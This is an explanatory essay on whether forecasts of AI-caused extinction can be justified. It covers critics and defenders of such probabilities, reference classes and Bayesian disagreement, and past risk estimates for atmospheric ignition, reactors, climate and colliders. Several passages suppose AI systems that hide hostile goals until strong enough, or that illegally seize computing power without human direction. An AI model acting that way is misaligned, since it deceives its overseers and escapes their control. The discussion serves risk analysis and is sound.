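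The same doubt applies to AI forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two AI forecasting services about a treaty between the US and China to slow AI down, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. The blogger, who supports such a treaty, decided that the question was too unusual for them, but admitted that this was an awkward moment to start doubting them. The blog's later post mentions only one study that supports forecasts as far as 25 years ahead, and its forecasters were human. The dashboard's 6% for 2050 is a forecast almost as far ahead, and no AI model has existed long enough to have a track record over that period.

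## Do probabilities mean anything when no data can settle them?

A 5% chance of human extinction is a subjective probability, not a frequency, because humanity can go extinct only once. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains that a subjective probability expresses how strongly a person believes something given what that person knows. In that sense every figure in the forecasting studies means something, but it describes the forecaster's belief, and a government needs a reason to share that belief before acting on it.

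The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no forecaster can supply such a reason. When they republished the essay in October 2026, they wrote that newer estimates were no more rigorous. They imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Nobody would take that figure seriously without evidence, and they think people should treat estimates of AI risk the same way.

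### Three ways to justify a probability

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's own judgement.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have had accidents. Those similar drivers are the reference class, and somebody has to decide who belongs in it, such as drivers in the same city or drivers of the same age. For car accidents, the choice might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Narayanan and Kapoor think no reference class is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. Other people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.

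A good theory can replace past cases as the basis for a probability. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a thief at exactly two thirds because he has worked out that the thief is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Asteroid risk is a real example. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can count craters on the Moon. Impacts become rarer with size in a regular way, so astronomers can extrapolate to sizes that nobody has seen hit the Earth. Physicists then use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

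Some forecasters have used the computing power of the brain to estimate how much a human-level AI would need. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions behind these estimates much shakier than the ones about asteroids, and the assumptions have no bearing on whether people would keep control. Other researchers agree that the theory is missing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for calculating p(doom). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores the pathways to a catastrophe but offers no calibrated way to turn the scores into a probability. Doing that would require an explicit probabilistic model and evidence to support it. Carlsmith's six premises look more like a theory, but he assigned every probability by judgement.

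Even a good model's estimate needs an allowance for the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose a model puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong and the risk is really 10%. The total risk is then about 0.1%, a thousand times the model's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the allowance. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom making this point about low-probability risks and add that nobody can calculate this allowance from the model itself, so somebody has to guess it.

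A further difficulty, raised by one reader of Narayanan and Kapoor, is that nobody can define a baseline for AI risk that leaves out efforts to reduce it, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Astronomers, by contrast, can leave human action out of an asteroid estimate, and climate forecasters can assume that nobody tries to cut emissions. Two people who both put the risk from AI at 5% may therefore be assuming very different amounts of safety work.

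### Can a track record stand in for an explanation?

A forecaster without past cases or a theory can still ask people to trust a good track record. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their long-run estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue mathematically that a track record couldn't reveal the relevant mistake.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. The first always reports it. The second does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case they report 1% and so overstate the risk. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, and about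 a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. They conclude that nobody could ever detect the second forecaster's habit.

That goes too far, because the calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on the ordinary questions hides the small difference on the rare ones. If they answer the same questions, their scores on 99% of them are identical and the luck cancels. The number of questions needed with the logarithmic score then falls to roughly 100,000, or to about a thousand if all the questions concern events with a true probability below 1%. Larger errors take fewer questions to detect. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 independent events should expect about three to happen. If none does, either the forecaster is overstating the risk or something with a one-in-twenty chance has happened.

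An organiser could therefore test forecasters on small risks by asking them hundreds of questions, each resolving within a year, about rare events such as dam failures and plane crashes. But dams and aircraft have long records and known ways of failing, and superintelligence has neither. Without a reference class, a forecaster's record on these questions is as hard to apply to superintelligence as the past cases themselves.

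Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the scoring rule pushes estimates up. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster scores better by reporting a number near the top of the plausible range. But this may not be a bias. If someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, they get the best expected score by answering about 0.5%, which is the average and the correct probability for them to act on. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the median may be closer to what people mean by a "true belief".

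### Why governments face a higher standard

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that officials, unlike gamblers, must justify the probabilities they act on, because a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download. The ban would burden the companies and people who benefit from these models, and officials would have to justify that burden by a future risk. They can only do so if the forecaster has explained how the risk was estimated.

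Officials may also misread such estimates. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their p(doom) were about a thousand times smaller.

They largely accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, but they object that these particular estimates lack support, though in theory that could change. They don't object to forecasts of extinction as academic work, and they accept that companies may find them useful. They also don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone or ask them to stop publishing.

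The argument about legitimacy doesn't depend on whether the numbers are accurate. Even if a forecaster is well calibrated, officials can't justify restrictions to the people affected by citing a figure the forecaster can't explain. But applied generally, this argument would rule out much of what governments ordinarily do. States buy weapons for wars that may never happen, based on judgements about other countries that many reasonable citizens reject.

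### Probabilities without frequencies

Scott Alexander makes a well-known case for giving numbers to one-off events in the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He imagines engineers who conclude that people are unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. They can't repeat the experiment, but everyone accepts that their conclusion is meaningful. People may then want to know how unlikely it is, since reaching Pluto and reaching the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 are both very unlikely, but to very different degrees. Alexander argues that percentages express these differences better than a growing list of adverbs.

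Some of these numbers are also accurate. Alexander gives the example of Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters, which put the chance that Joe Biden would be impeached at 17%. Events that such forecasters give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who relied on their figures would do better than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander suggests that someone who still denies that 17% is a probability can call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way.

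Another objection is that a number suggests more knowledge than the forecaster has. Alexander replies that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much the forecaster knows. A person should give heads a 50% chance whether they know the coin is fair or know only that it is biased in an unknown direction. Their knowledge affects how they respond to new evidence. After ten heads in a row, someone certain that the coin is fair still gives heads a 50% chance on the next flip, while someone who began by thinking every bias equally likely gives it 92%.

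This defence justifies stating beliefs as numbers, but it gives less support to the numbers people state about AI. Samotsvety's 17% has authority because of the group's record on political questions that resolve, and nobody can show that Alexander's 20% for AI destroying all humans before 2100 has the same properties. He agrees that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars.

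Alexander also writes that someone with no knowledge at all should give AI a 50% chance of being able to destroy the world, and that people who object are relying on something they know, such as that most technologies have been harmless. But the 50% depends on how you divide the possibilities. If you count "everyone dies", "some people die" and "nobody dies" as three outcomes, the same reasoning gives each a third, so a forecaster can't get a figure from ignorance alone.

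### Past cases for an event without precedent

Tetlock thinks that even events that look unique belong to reference classes. In a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, he gives the example of Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015, which would have been the first by any country. A forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a state leaving an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion, and look up how often each happens.

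People estimating the risk from AI can pick a reference class to suit their conclusion. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* points out that none of about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, which suggests a rate near 0%. But a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier human-like one about a dozen times, and the post says the newcomers wiped out their predecessors each time, which suggests a rate near 100%. Forecasters call trading such comparisons back and forth "reference class tennis".

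In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected many such classes instead of choosing one. The table gives results for five of them, over 50 years where possible.

| Reference class | Frequency | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New species much more intelligent than the others | share of other species driven extinct | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
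| Consumer products | share with a serious defect | near 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems up to 2023 | chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed dangers, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The averages differ by a factor of more than 1,200. Freitas-Groff concludes that the classes support a starting estimate for extinction by 2070 of anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in six, with averages from 0.03% to 4% depending on how one combines them. The classes give much higher figures for the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control, averaging 16% to 26%.

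The inventions row of the table depends heavily on judgement. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard assumption under which $n$ harmless inventions give the next one a $0.5/(n+1)$ chance of causing extinction. Seven harmless inventions give about 6% and 81 give 0.6%, roughly the two ends of the range in the table, so the result depends on how many past inventions count as threatening. Another standard assumption, $1/(n+2)$, nearly doubles both figures.

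The record of past inventions alone sets only an upper limit on the chance that a threatening invention kills everyone. If that chance were 48%, people would still survive seven such inventions in a row about one time in a hundred. By that standard, surviving seven inventions rules out only rates above about half, and surviving 81 rules out rates above about 5.5%. These limits may be too low, because people can count past inventions only if they survived them.

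Freitas-Groff accepts that critics can keep proposing rival reference classes, but doesn't think this defeats the method, since some classes are more plausible than others. Comparing the classes shows that to reach a high probability, somebody has to believe AI will affect humans roughly as humans affected other animals. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this doesn't settle the probability, but they go too far in saying that the classes tell us nothing, because a person who claims 90% has to explain why nearly every class suggests a lower probability.

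### The number nobody states

A decision about AI still depends on the probability of catastrophe even if nobody estimates it. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press, that existential risk is a "distant possibility" like every other future, and that society should go ahead. Alexander objects that total uncertainty is no reason to expect a good outcome. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien ship approaching Earth, the lack of precedent wouldn't reassure anyone. He asks whether "distant possibility" means 1%, 5 to 10%, or the 33% that Alexander gave at the time. Cowen's advice makes sense at some of those figures and perhaps not at others, but by using the phrase he avoids choosing one.

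Narayanan and Kapoor face a similar objection. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader replied that if no estimate of the risk is reliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that good policies should also work if the risk is high.

Their answer is that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, just as a court acquits a defendant when the evidence is weak, without claiming that the defendant is probably innocent. The comparison supports them as long as they only oppose a restriction for lack of evidence. Once they predict that restrictions would make extinction more likely, they are forecasting the same unprecedented event and need the same justification as everyone else.

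### When two theories fit the same history

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that evidence may never settle disagreements about the probability of an AI catastrophe, even for a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. The post calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks converge on it given the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical because routine observations keep correcting everyone's estimate.

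The argument starts from Bayes' rule. Let $T_1$ be a theory on which people will lose control of superintelligence, $T_2$ a theory on which they will keep it, and $E$ the evidence so far:

$$\frac{P(T_1 \mid E)}{P(T_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(T_1)}{P(T_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid T_1)}{P(E \mid T_2)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how strongly the two theories predicted what happened. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and both theories allow for everything that has happened so far. If they predicted those events equally well, the ratio is 1 and nobody should change the odds they assign to the theories.

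Suppose an optimist gives $T_1$ a probability of 2% and a pessimist gives it 60%, and that $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the only two theories. They then observe an event that is 1.1 times as likely under $T_1$ as under $T_2$. The optimist's odds on $T_1$ rise from 0.0204 to 0.0224, a probability of 2.2%, and the pessimist's rise from 1.5 to 1.65, a probability of 62.3%. The gap between them grows from 58 to 60 percentage points. If the event is instead 1.1 times as likely under $T_2$, they end at 1.8% and 57.7%, which are 56 points apart. The pessimist would need about 45 independent pieces of evidence of this strength, all favouring $T_2$, to reach the optimist's original 2%.

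The pessimist's odds are 73.5 times the optimist's, and that ratio stays the same after any evidence that both interpret in the same way. The two can still come to agree in practice if strong evidence pushes both probabilities close to 0 or both close to 1, but this doesn't happen when the likelihood ratios are near 1.

Econometricians call this situation partial identification, meaning that even unlimited data of the available kind would only confine a quantity to a range. The post takes the concept from the economist Charles Manski. Suppose a fifth of the people in a survey never reply, and half of those who reply say yes. The true share of yes answers is between 40% and 60%, depending on what the others would have said. Surveying a million more people wouldn't narrow the range if a fifth of them also didn't reply. Anyone who reports 50% is assuming that half of the people who didn't reply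 would have said yes.

The same would hold for AI if the evidence can't separate the theories. If $T_1$ implies a 90% chance of catastrophe and $T_2$ a 1% chance, the data are consistent with any estimate from 1% to 90%. The optimist, who gives $T_1$ a 2% chance of being true, gets a total risk of about 2.8%, while the pessimist, who gives it 60%, gets about 54%. Their estimates differ only because their starting beliefs do.

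A reasoner could try to avoid this problem by averaging over every possible theory and giving simpler ones more weight. The post replies that simplicity depends on the language used to describe the theories, a weakness the Legg-Hutter score shares. A theory that takes one line in one language may take pages in another. The odds computed in two languages can differ by at most a factor of two for each bit needed to translate between them. But ten bits, slightly more than one typed character, can be enough to turn a probability of 2% into 95%.

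The post's second argument concerns the common definition of existential catastrophe as a permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite stretch of history can show that a loss is permanent, because people might recover later, so any workable test for "permanent" will put some futures in the wrong category. This is a problem for Ord's and Carlsmith's definitions, but not for the questions in the forecasting studies, since survivors can check whether a tenth of humanity has died by a certain date.

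### The planet that no meteor had hit

A reader of the post described a planet that no meteor has ever hit, whose inhabitants see an object the size of the Moon heading straight for them. They have no past cases, but they know enough physics and geology to work out that they will probably die. The reader thought we should be able to estimate the risk from AI in the same way, because we have so much information about algorithms, economics and politics, and that an ideal reasoner could simulate a million civilizations building superintelligence and count how many survive.

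The post's author agreed about the planet. Its inhabitants face an unprecedented event, but they know the mechanism from watching gravity move other objects. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism. Some expect systems to pretend to share human goals until they are strong enough to act on their own, and others expect companies, markets and governments to keep correcting the systems as they improve. More computing power wouldn't help, because a simulation needs the right rules, and people disagree about the rules.

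The reader's example shows that a lack of precedent alone doesn't rule out estimating an event's probability. But the author is right that the example doesn't carry over to AI as things stand. There is no accepted theory of what goals a trained system will have, so nobody can do a calculation like the inhabitants'.

But the post's conclusion requires the likelihood ratio to stay near 1, which happens only if the theories predict the same observations. The post mostly assumes that they do. It even claims that a thousand years of safe AI would leave people's starting beliefs unchanged. That is true of a theory on which disaster comes only at a level of ability that nobody reaches in those thousand years, but not of one that gives a date or a rate for disaster. If $T_1$ implies a 10% chance of catastrophe in each year after superintelligence arrives, and $T_2$ implies almost none, then 20 such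 years without a catastrophe are about eight times as likely under $T_2$. The pessimist's 60% would fall to about 15%.

The argument is therefore strongest now, before any superintelligence exists, which is when governments have to decide. It applies to the evidence collected so far and doesn't prove that better evidence is impossible.

### Observations that would separate the theories

The LessWrong post proposes that people with rival theories agree on precursors, observable events that should come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing power without human direction. They must also agree in advance whether each event would raise or lower their estimates, or they may draw opposite lessons from it. Suppose a new model finds a huge number of unknown software flaws. One person concludes that AI abilities are growing faster than our control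 over them, while another expects the scare to bring on regulation in time. If the optimist assigns this news a ratio of 0.8 for $T_1$ and the pessimist assigns it 1.25, their estimates move to 1.6% and 65%, further apart than before.

The table shows how much different observations would help if both sides had agreed on the probabilities beforehand. All the probabilities are invented.

| Observation | Chance if control will fail | Chance if control will hold | Ratio | 2% becomes | 60% becomes |
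|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes graduate exams in mathematics and physics | 99% | 99% | 1 | 2% | 60% |
| An AI illegally acquires $100 million of computing power | 30% | 1% | 30 | 38% | 98% |
| No AI does so by the deadline | 70% | 99% | 0.71 | 1.4% | 51% |
| A reliable inspection of many AI systems' goals finds no hostile ones | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 0.2% | 14% |

More than 1,300 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defines parity by graduate exams. This milestone is easy to score, but both theories predict it, so reaching it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the danger.

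The second and third rows show why precursors help less than people hope. The theft would change both people's estimates a lot, but the optimist gives it only a 1.6% chance of happening and the pessimist an 18% chance. It probably won't happen, which would leave them 50 points apart. The best questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study of sceptics and concerned forecasters had the same weakness. The smaller disasters Harford hopes to learn from would help us choose between the theories only if the theories predict different numbers of them, and both could predict plenty of fraud and hacking.

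Inspection would change the estimate more because either result would be informative, but it would have to examine something other than behaviour. The theory that AI systems hide hostile goals until they are strong and the theory that they have no hostile goals both predict good behaviour in tests, so good behaviour gives a ratio near 1. The 10% and 90% in the table assume a method that reads a system's goals from its internal workings and that researchers have checked on systems whose goals they already know. If the method missed most hidden goals, both chances would be close to 90%, and the last row would look like the first.

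## How have other fields calculated risks before the key quantities were known?

Physicists, engineers and climate scientists have estimated dangers before anyone had measured the key quantities. Several of those estimates are decades old, so we can judge the methods by their results.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

During the Second World War, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, worried that an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. If it made the air hot enough, nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy, which would heat the nitrogen around them, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculation of this risk in LA-602, a 1946 report from the project's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

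When Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse. They didn't need the true rate, because the reaction can spread only if it produces energy faster than the hot air loses it, and they understood the loss much better. Hot electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is so transparent to it. The physicists therefore assumed the highest rate of energy production they could justify and checked whether it ever exceeded the loss.

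"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) assumes that two nitrogen nuclei react every time they touch, which corresponds to a target area of about 2 barns (a barn is $10^{-24}$ square centimetres). Measurements of neutrons hitting nitrogen had found peaks of only about an eighth of a barn. The paper also assumes that each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) and that all of this energy stays where the reaction happened.

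Even then, the losses were larger than the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest, a factor of about 1.6, just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. According to the report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, only bombs that greatly exceed those "now under consideration" could heat the air that much. The physicists still mentioned a remote possibility that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and they wanted further work because the argument was complex and the experimental data were poor. Hundreds of nuclear tests since then, including a Soviet one of about 50 megatons in 1961, have not ignited the atmosphere.

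Assuming the worst about every unknown quantity works when a theory limits how bad the worst case can be. Two nuclei can't react more often than they collide, and a reaction can't release more energy than the nuclei contain. No accepted theory of AI systems' goals or abilities rules out a hostile system of unlimited ability, so the same method applied to AI gives a risk of 100%.

### Why Castle Bravo was twice as powerful as expected

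Eight years later, Los Alamos scientists had to forecast the actual yield of a new hydrogen bomb, not just an upper limit. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives their prediction for the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954 as 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

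The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked the tritium produced by lithium-7, the heavier of the two forms of lithium in the bomb's fuel. Both forms can produce tritium, which is a fuel for fusion. This explanation is plausible because physicists' estimate of how readily lithium-7 produces tritium rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954.

It is also false, according to Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. Working at Los Alamos, they recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes and found that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. A colleague at Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, got similar results with that laboratory's own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, but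 they think the real reason may never be fully understood.

The Bravo test therefore shows that experts with a good theory can be wrong by a factor of two, but it is poor evidence for what usually causes such errors. Experts repeated the wrong explanation for the Bravo error for decades, even in internal Los Alamos documents. If forecasters of AI progress are badly wrong, the first convincing explanation for their error may also be wrong.

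### The probability of a reactor meltdown

Nuclear engineers in the early 1970s needed to estimate the probability of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts. Commercial reactors in the United States had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a core melt, which showed only that the probability wasn't very high.

Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, describes earlier failed attempts to estimate the probability of a reactor disaster. In 1953 General Electric, which ran plutonium reactors for the government, tried to combine the probabilities of small malfunctions but couldn't think of every path to a disaster. Some experts consulted for a 1957 study refused to give any number, because a number would suggest that the probability could be known. In 1965 a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic accident at between $10^{-8}$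 and $10^{-16}$ per year, a range so wide and so optimistic that the government's Atomic Energy Commission rejected it.

The commission tried again in 1972 and recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the work. Stephen Hanauer, the official who recruited him, wrote, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" (American Nuclear Society, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

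Rasmussen's team made two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and traces what happens depending on whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a whole system and works backwards to the pumps, valves and human mistakes that could cause it. Pumps and valves fail often enough to leave records, so the team could estimate how often a system would fail, even if it had never failed.

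The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for a hundred reactors. The team thought its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five either way. It acknowledged that it couldn't prove it had considered every possible accident, but thought it unlikely that it had missed one that would change the overall risk much.

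### What the reviewers found, and what happened next

After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but criticised the statistics, the lack of data and a summary that made reactors look safer than the study could show. They were certain the error bands were too narrow, but couldn't say by how much, or whether the estimate itself was too high or too low.

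One reason was the treatment of common-cause failures, in which a single fault disables several parts at once. Suppose each of two backup pumps fails one time in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in a million. But if a tenth of the failures come from a maintenance mistake that affects both, they fail together about one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often. More precise data on single pumps would not reveal the error of assuming independence.

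In January 1979 the NRC stated that it no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable, in a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). Ten weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Its backup pumps had failed because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and misleading instruments led the operators to shut down pumps they needed. Rasmussen's team hadn't foreseen this exact sequence and had analysed a different reactor design. But it had found that small leaks and human error were major sources of risk, at a time when regulators concentrated on large pipe breaks. The accident saved the study's reputation, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011).

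The accident provides less evidence about the study's estimate of core melt risk. It came after about 400 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States. At one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt by then was about 2%. At the top of the study's range, one in 4,000, it was about 10%. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* judged the accident consistent with the study's probabilities. That is fair, but one accident is also consistent with a risk several times higher.

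Defenders of the 1975 study accepted part of the criticism. Science Applications, Inc., a contractor, concluded in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study's average estimate was probably 12 times too high, but that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. In 1990, an NRC study of five plants used 15 more years of data and found them safer than the 1975 figures suggested. It also covered types of failure that engineers had barely recognised in 1975, such as leaking seals on the pumps that circulate the cooling water.

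Rasmussen's team had also concluded that earthquakes and fires add little to the risk, but Lewis and his colleagues were unconvinced. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Fukushima plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The method worked quite well for ranking the causes of accidents within a plant, but poorly for estimating how far off its total risk figure could be.

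The NRC similarly told its staff that they could use the study's probabilities to compare designs or safety rules, but not as the main basis for a decision. Analysts who apply probabilistic risk assessment to AI could likewise rank two systems by risk without trusting the total risk estimate for either.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that AI differs only in degree from such cases. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either, and experts often have to estimate probabilities from qualitative judgements. This is a good reply to anyone who demands observed frequencies before taking a risk seriously, but the difference in degree is large. Rasmussen's team had failure records for pumps and valves and knew the physics of melting fuel, while nobody has comparable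 records for the steps by which people might lose control of a superintelligence.

### Forty years with the same range of warming

Climate scientists have worked for much longer without knowing a key quantity, climate sensitivity, which is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, gave the same range in 1990. It raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 and returned it to 1.5°C in 2013.

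A simple formula shows why the range was so hard to narrow. A doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and warming also melts ice and alters clouds. If these feedbacks together supply a fraction $f$ of the final warming, then

$$\Delta T = \frac{1.2}{1-f}$$

| Feedback fraction $f$ | Climate sensitivity |
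|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5°C |
| 0.5 | 2.4°C |
| 0.6 | 3.0°C |
| 0.7 | 4.0°C |
| 0.8 | 6.0°C |

Each equal increase in $f$ adds more warming than the last. Modest uncertainty about clouds, the least understood feedback, therefore leaves a long tail of high warming estimates that is hard to rule out.

In 2021 the IPCC narrowed its likely range for the long-term warming caused by doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide to 2.5–4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. Faster computers alone hadn't narrowed the range in four decades. Combining separate kinds of evidence helped, including studies of clouds, warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. Each kind made different values unlikely, and their errors were largely independent.

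In 2010, before the range for climate sensitivity had been narrowed, the US government estimated the damage done by each additional tonne of carbon dioxide. It gave climate sensitivity a probability distribution with a median of 3°C and a two-thirds chance of lying between 2 and 4.5°C, then ran Monte Carlo simulations with three economic models. The average damage was about $21 per tonne when future harms were discounted by 3% a year, $5 at 5%, and $35 at 2.5%. The average therefore varied sevenfold depending on how much weight future harms received, which climate measurements can't settle.

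Forecasts of warming also fared well. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten matched, and 14 did after they corrected for the difference between assumed and actual emissions. These matches didn't reveal the climate sensitivity, however, because the oceans absorb heat slowly. For the first few decades, a planet with a sensitivity of 2.5°C warms much like one with a sensitivity of 4°C. AI forecasters have the same problem when people who disagree about the long-run danger expect similar progress over the next few years.

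Climate scientists could calculate risks using a wide range of values for an unknown quantity because they agreed on what that quantity was and how it entered the formula. AI forecasters disagree about both. Someone could put a distribution on time horizons and simulate thousands of futures, but the simulation would need a formula that turns a time horizon into deaths, and people dispute the shape of that formula.

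### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some people feared that particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, could create a black hole that swallows the Earth, or a form of matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, though physicists hadn't published any such odds.

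Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a formula for the allowance that such a figure needs in case the argument behind it is wrong. Let $q$ be the chance that the argument is flawed, $r$ the risk if it is sound, and $s$ the risk if it is flawed. The total risk is

$$R = r\,(1-q) + s\,q$$

A safety report estimates only $r$. Suppose it claims one in a billion, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The total is

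$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the claimed figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so making the original calculation more precise would change nothing.

One in a thousand is a reasonable guess for the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and his colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if they all checked papers as closely as the top journals do. Many flawed papers escape retraction, but physics may have fewer errors than medicine. The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and the result depends almost entirely on it. The table changes only this number and keeps the other two from the example.

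| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea of the right value for colliders. They also respond to the objection that their formula would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause disaster, and the two tiny risks cancel.

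The formula has already proved relevant once. The safety case for an earlier American collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year. It reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying planets or stars. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival would look the same even if such disasters were common. They corrected for this by using the rate at which planets form. Their new limit, below one in a trillion per year, was lower than the old one, so the safety case's conclusion held despite the flaw in its argument.

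The evidence from nuclear tests has the same gap. The fact that the atmosphere hasn't burned is, by itself, little evidence about whether it could have, because nobody would be here if it had. Confidence that it couldn't have burned has to come from the physics.

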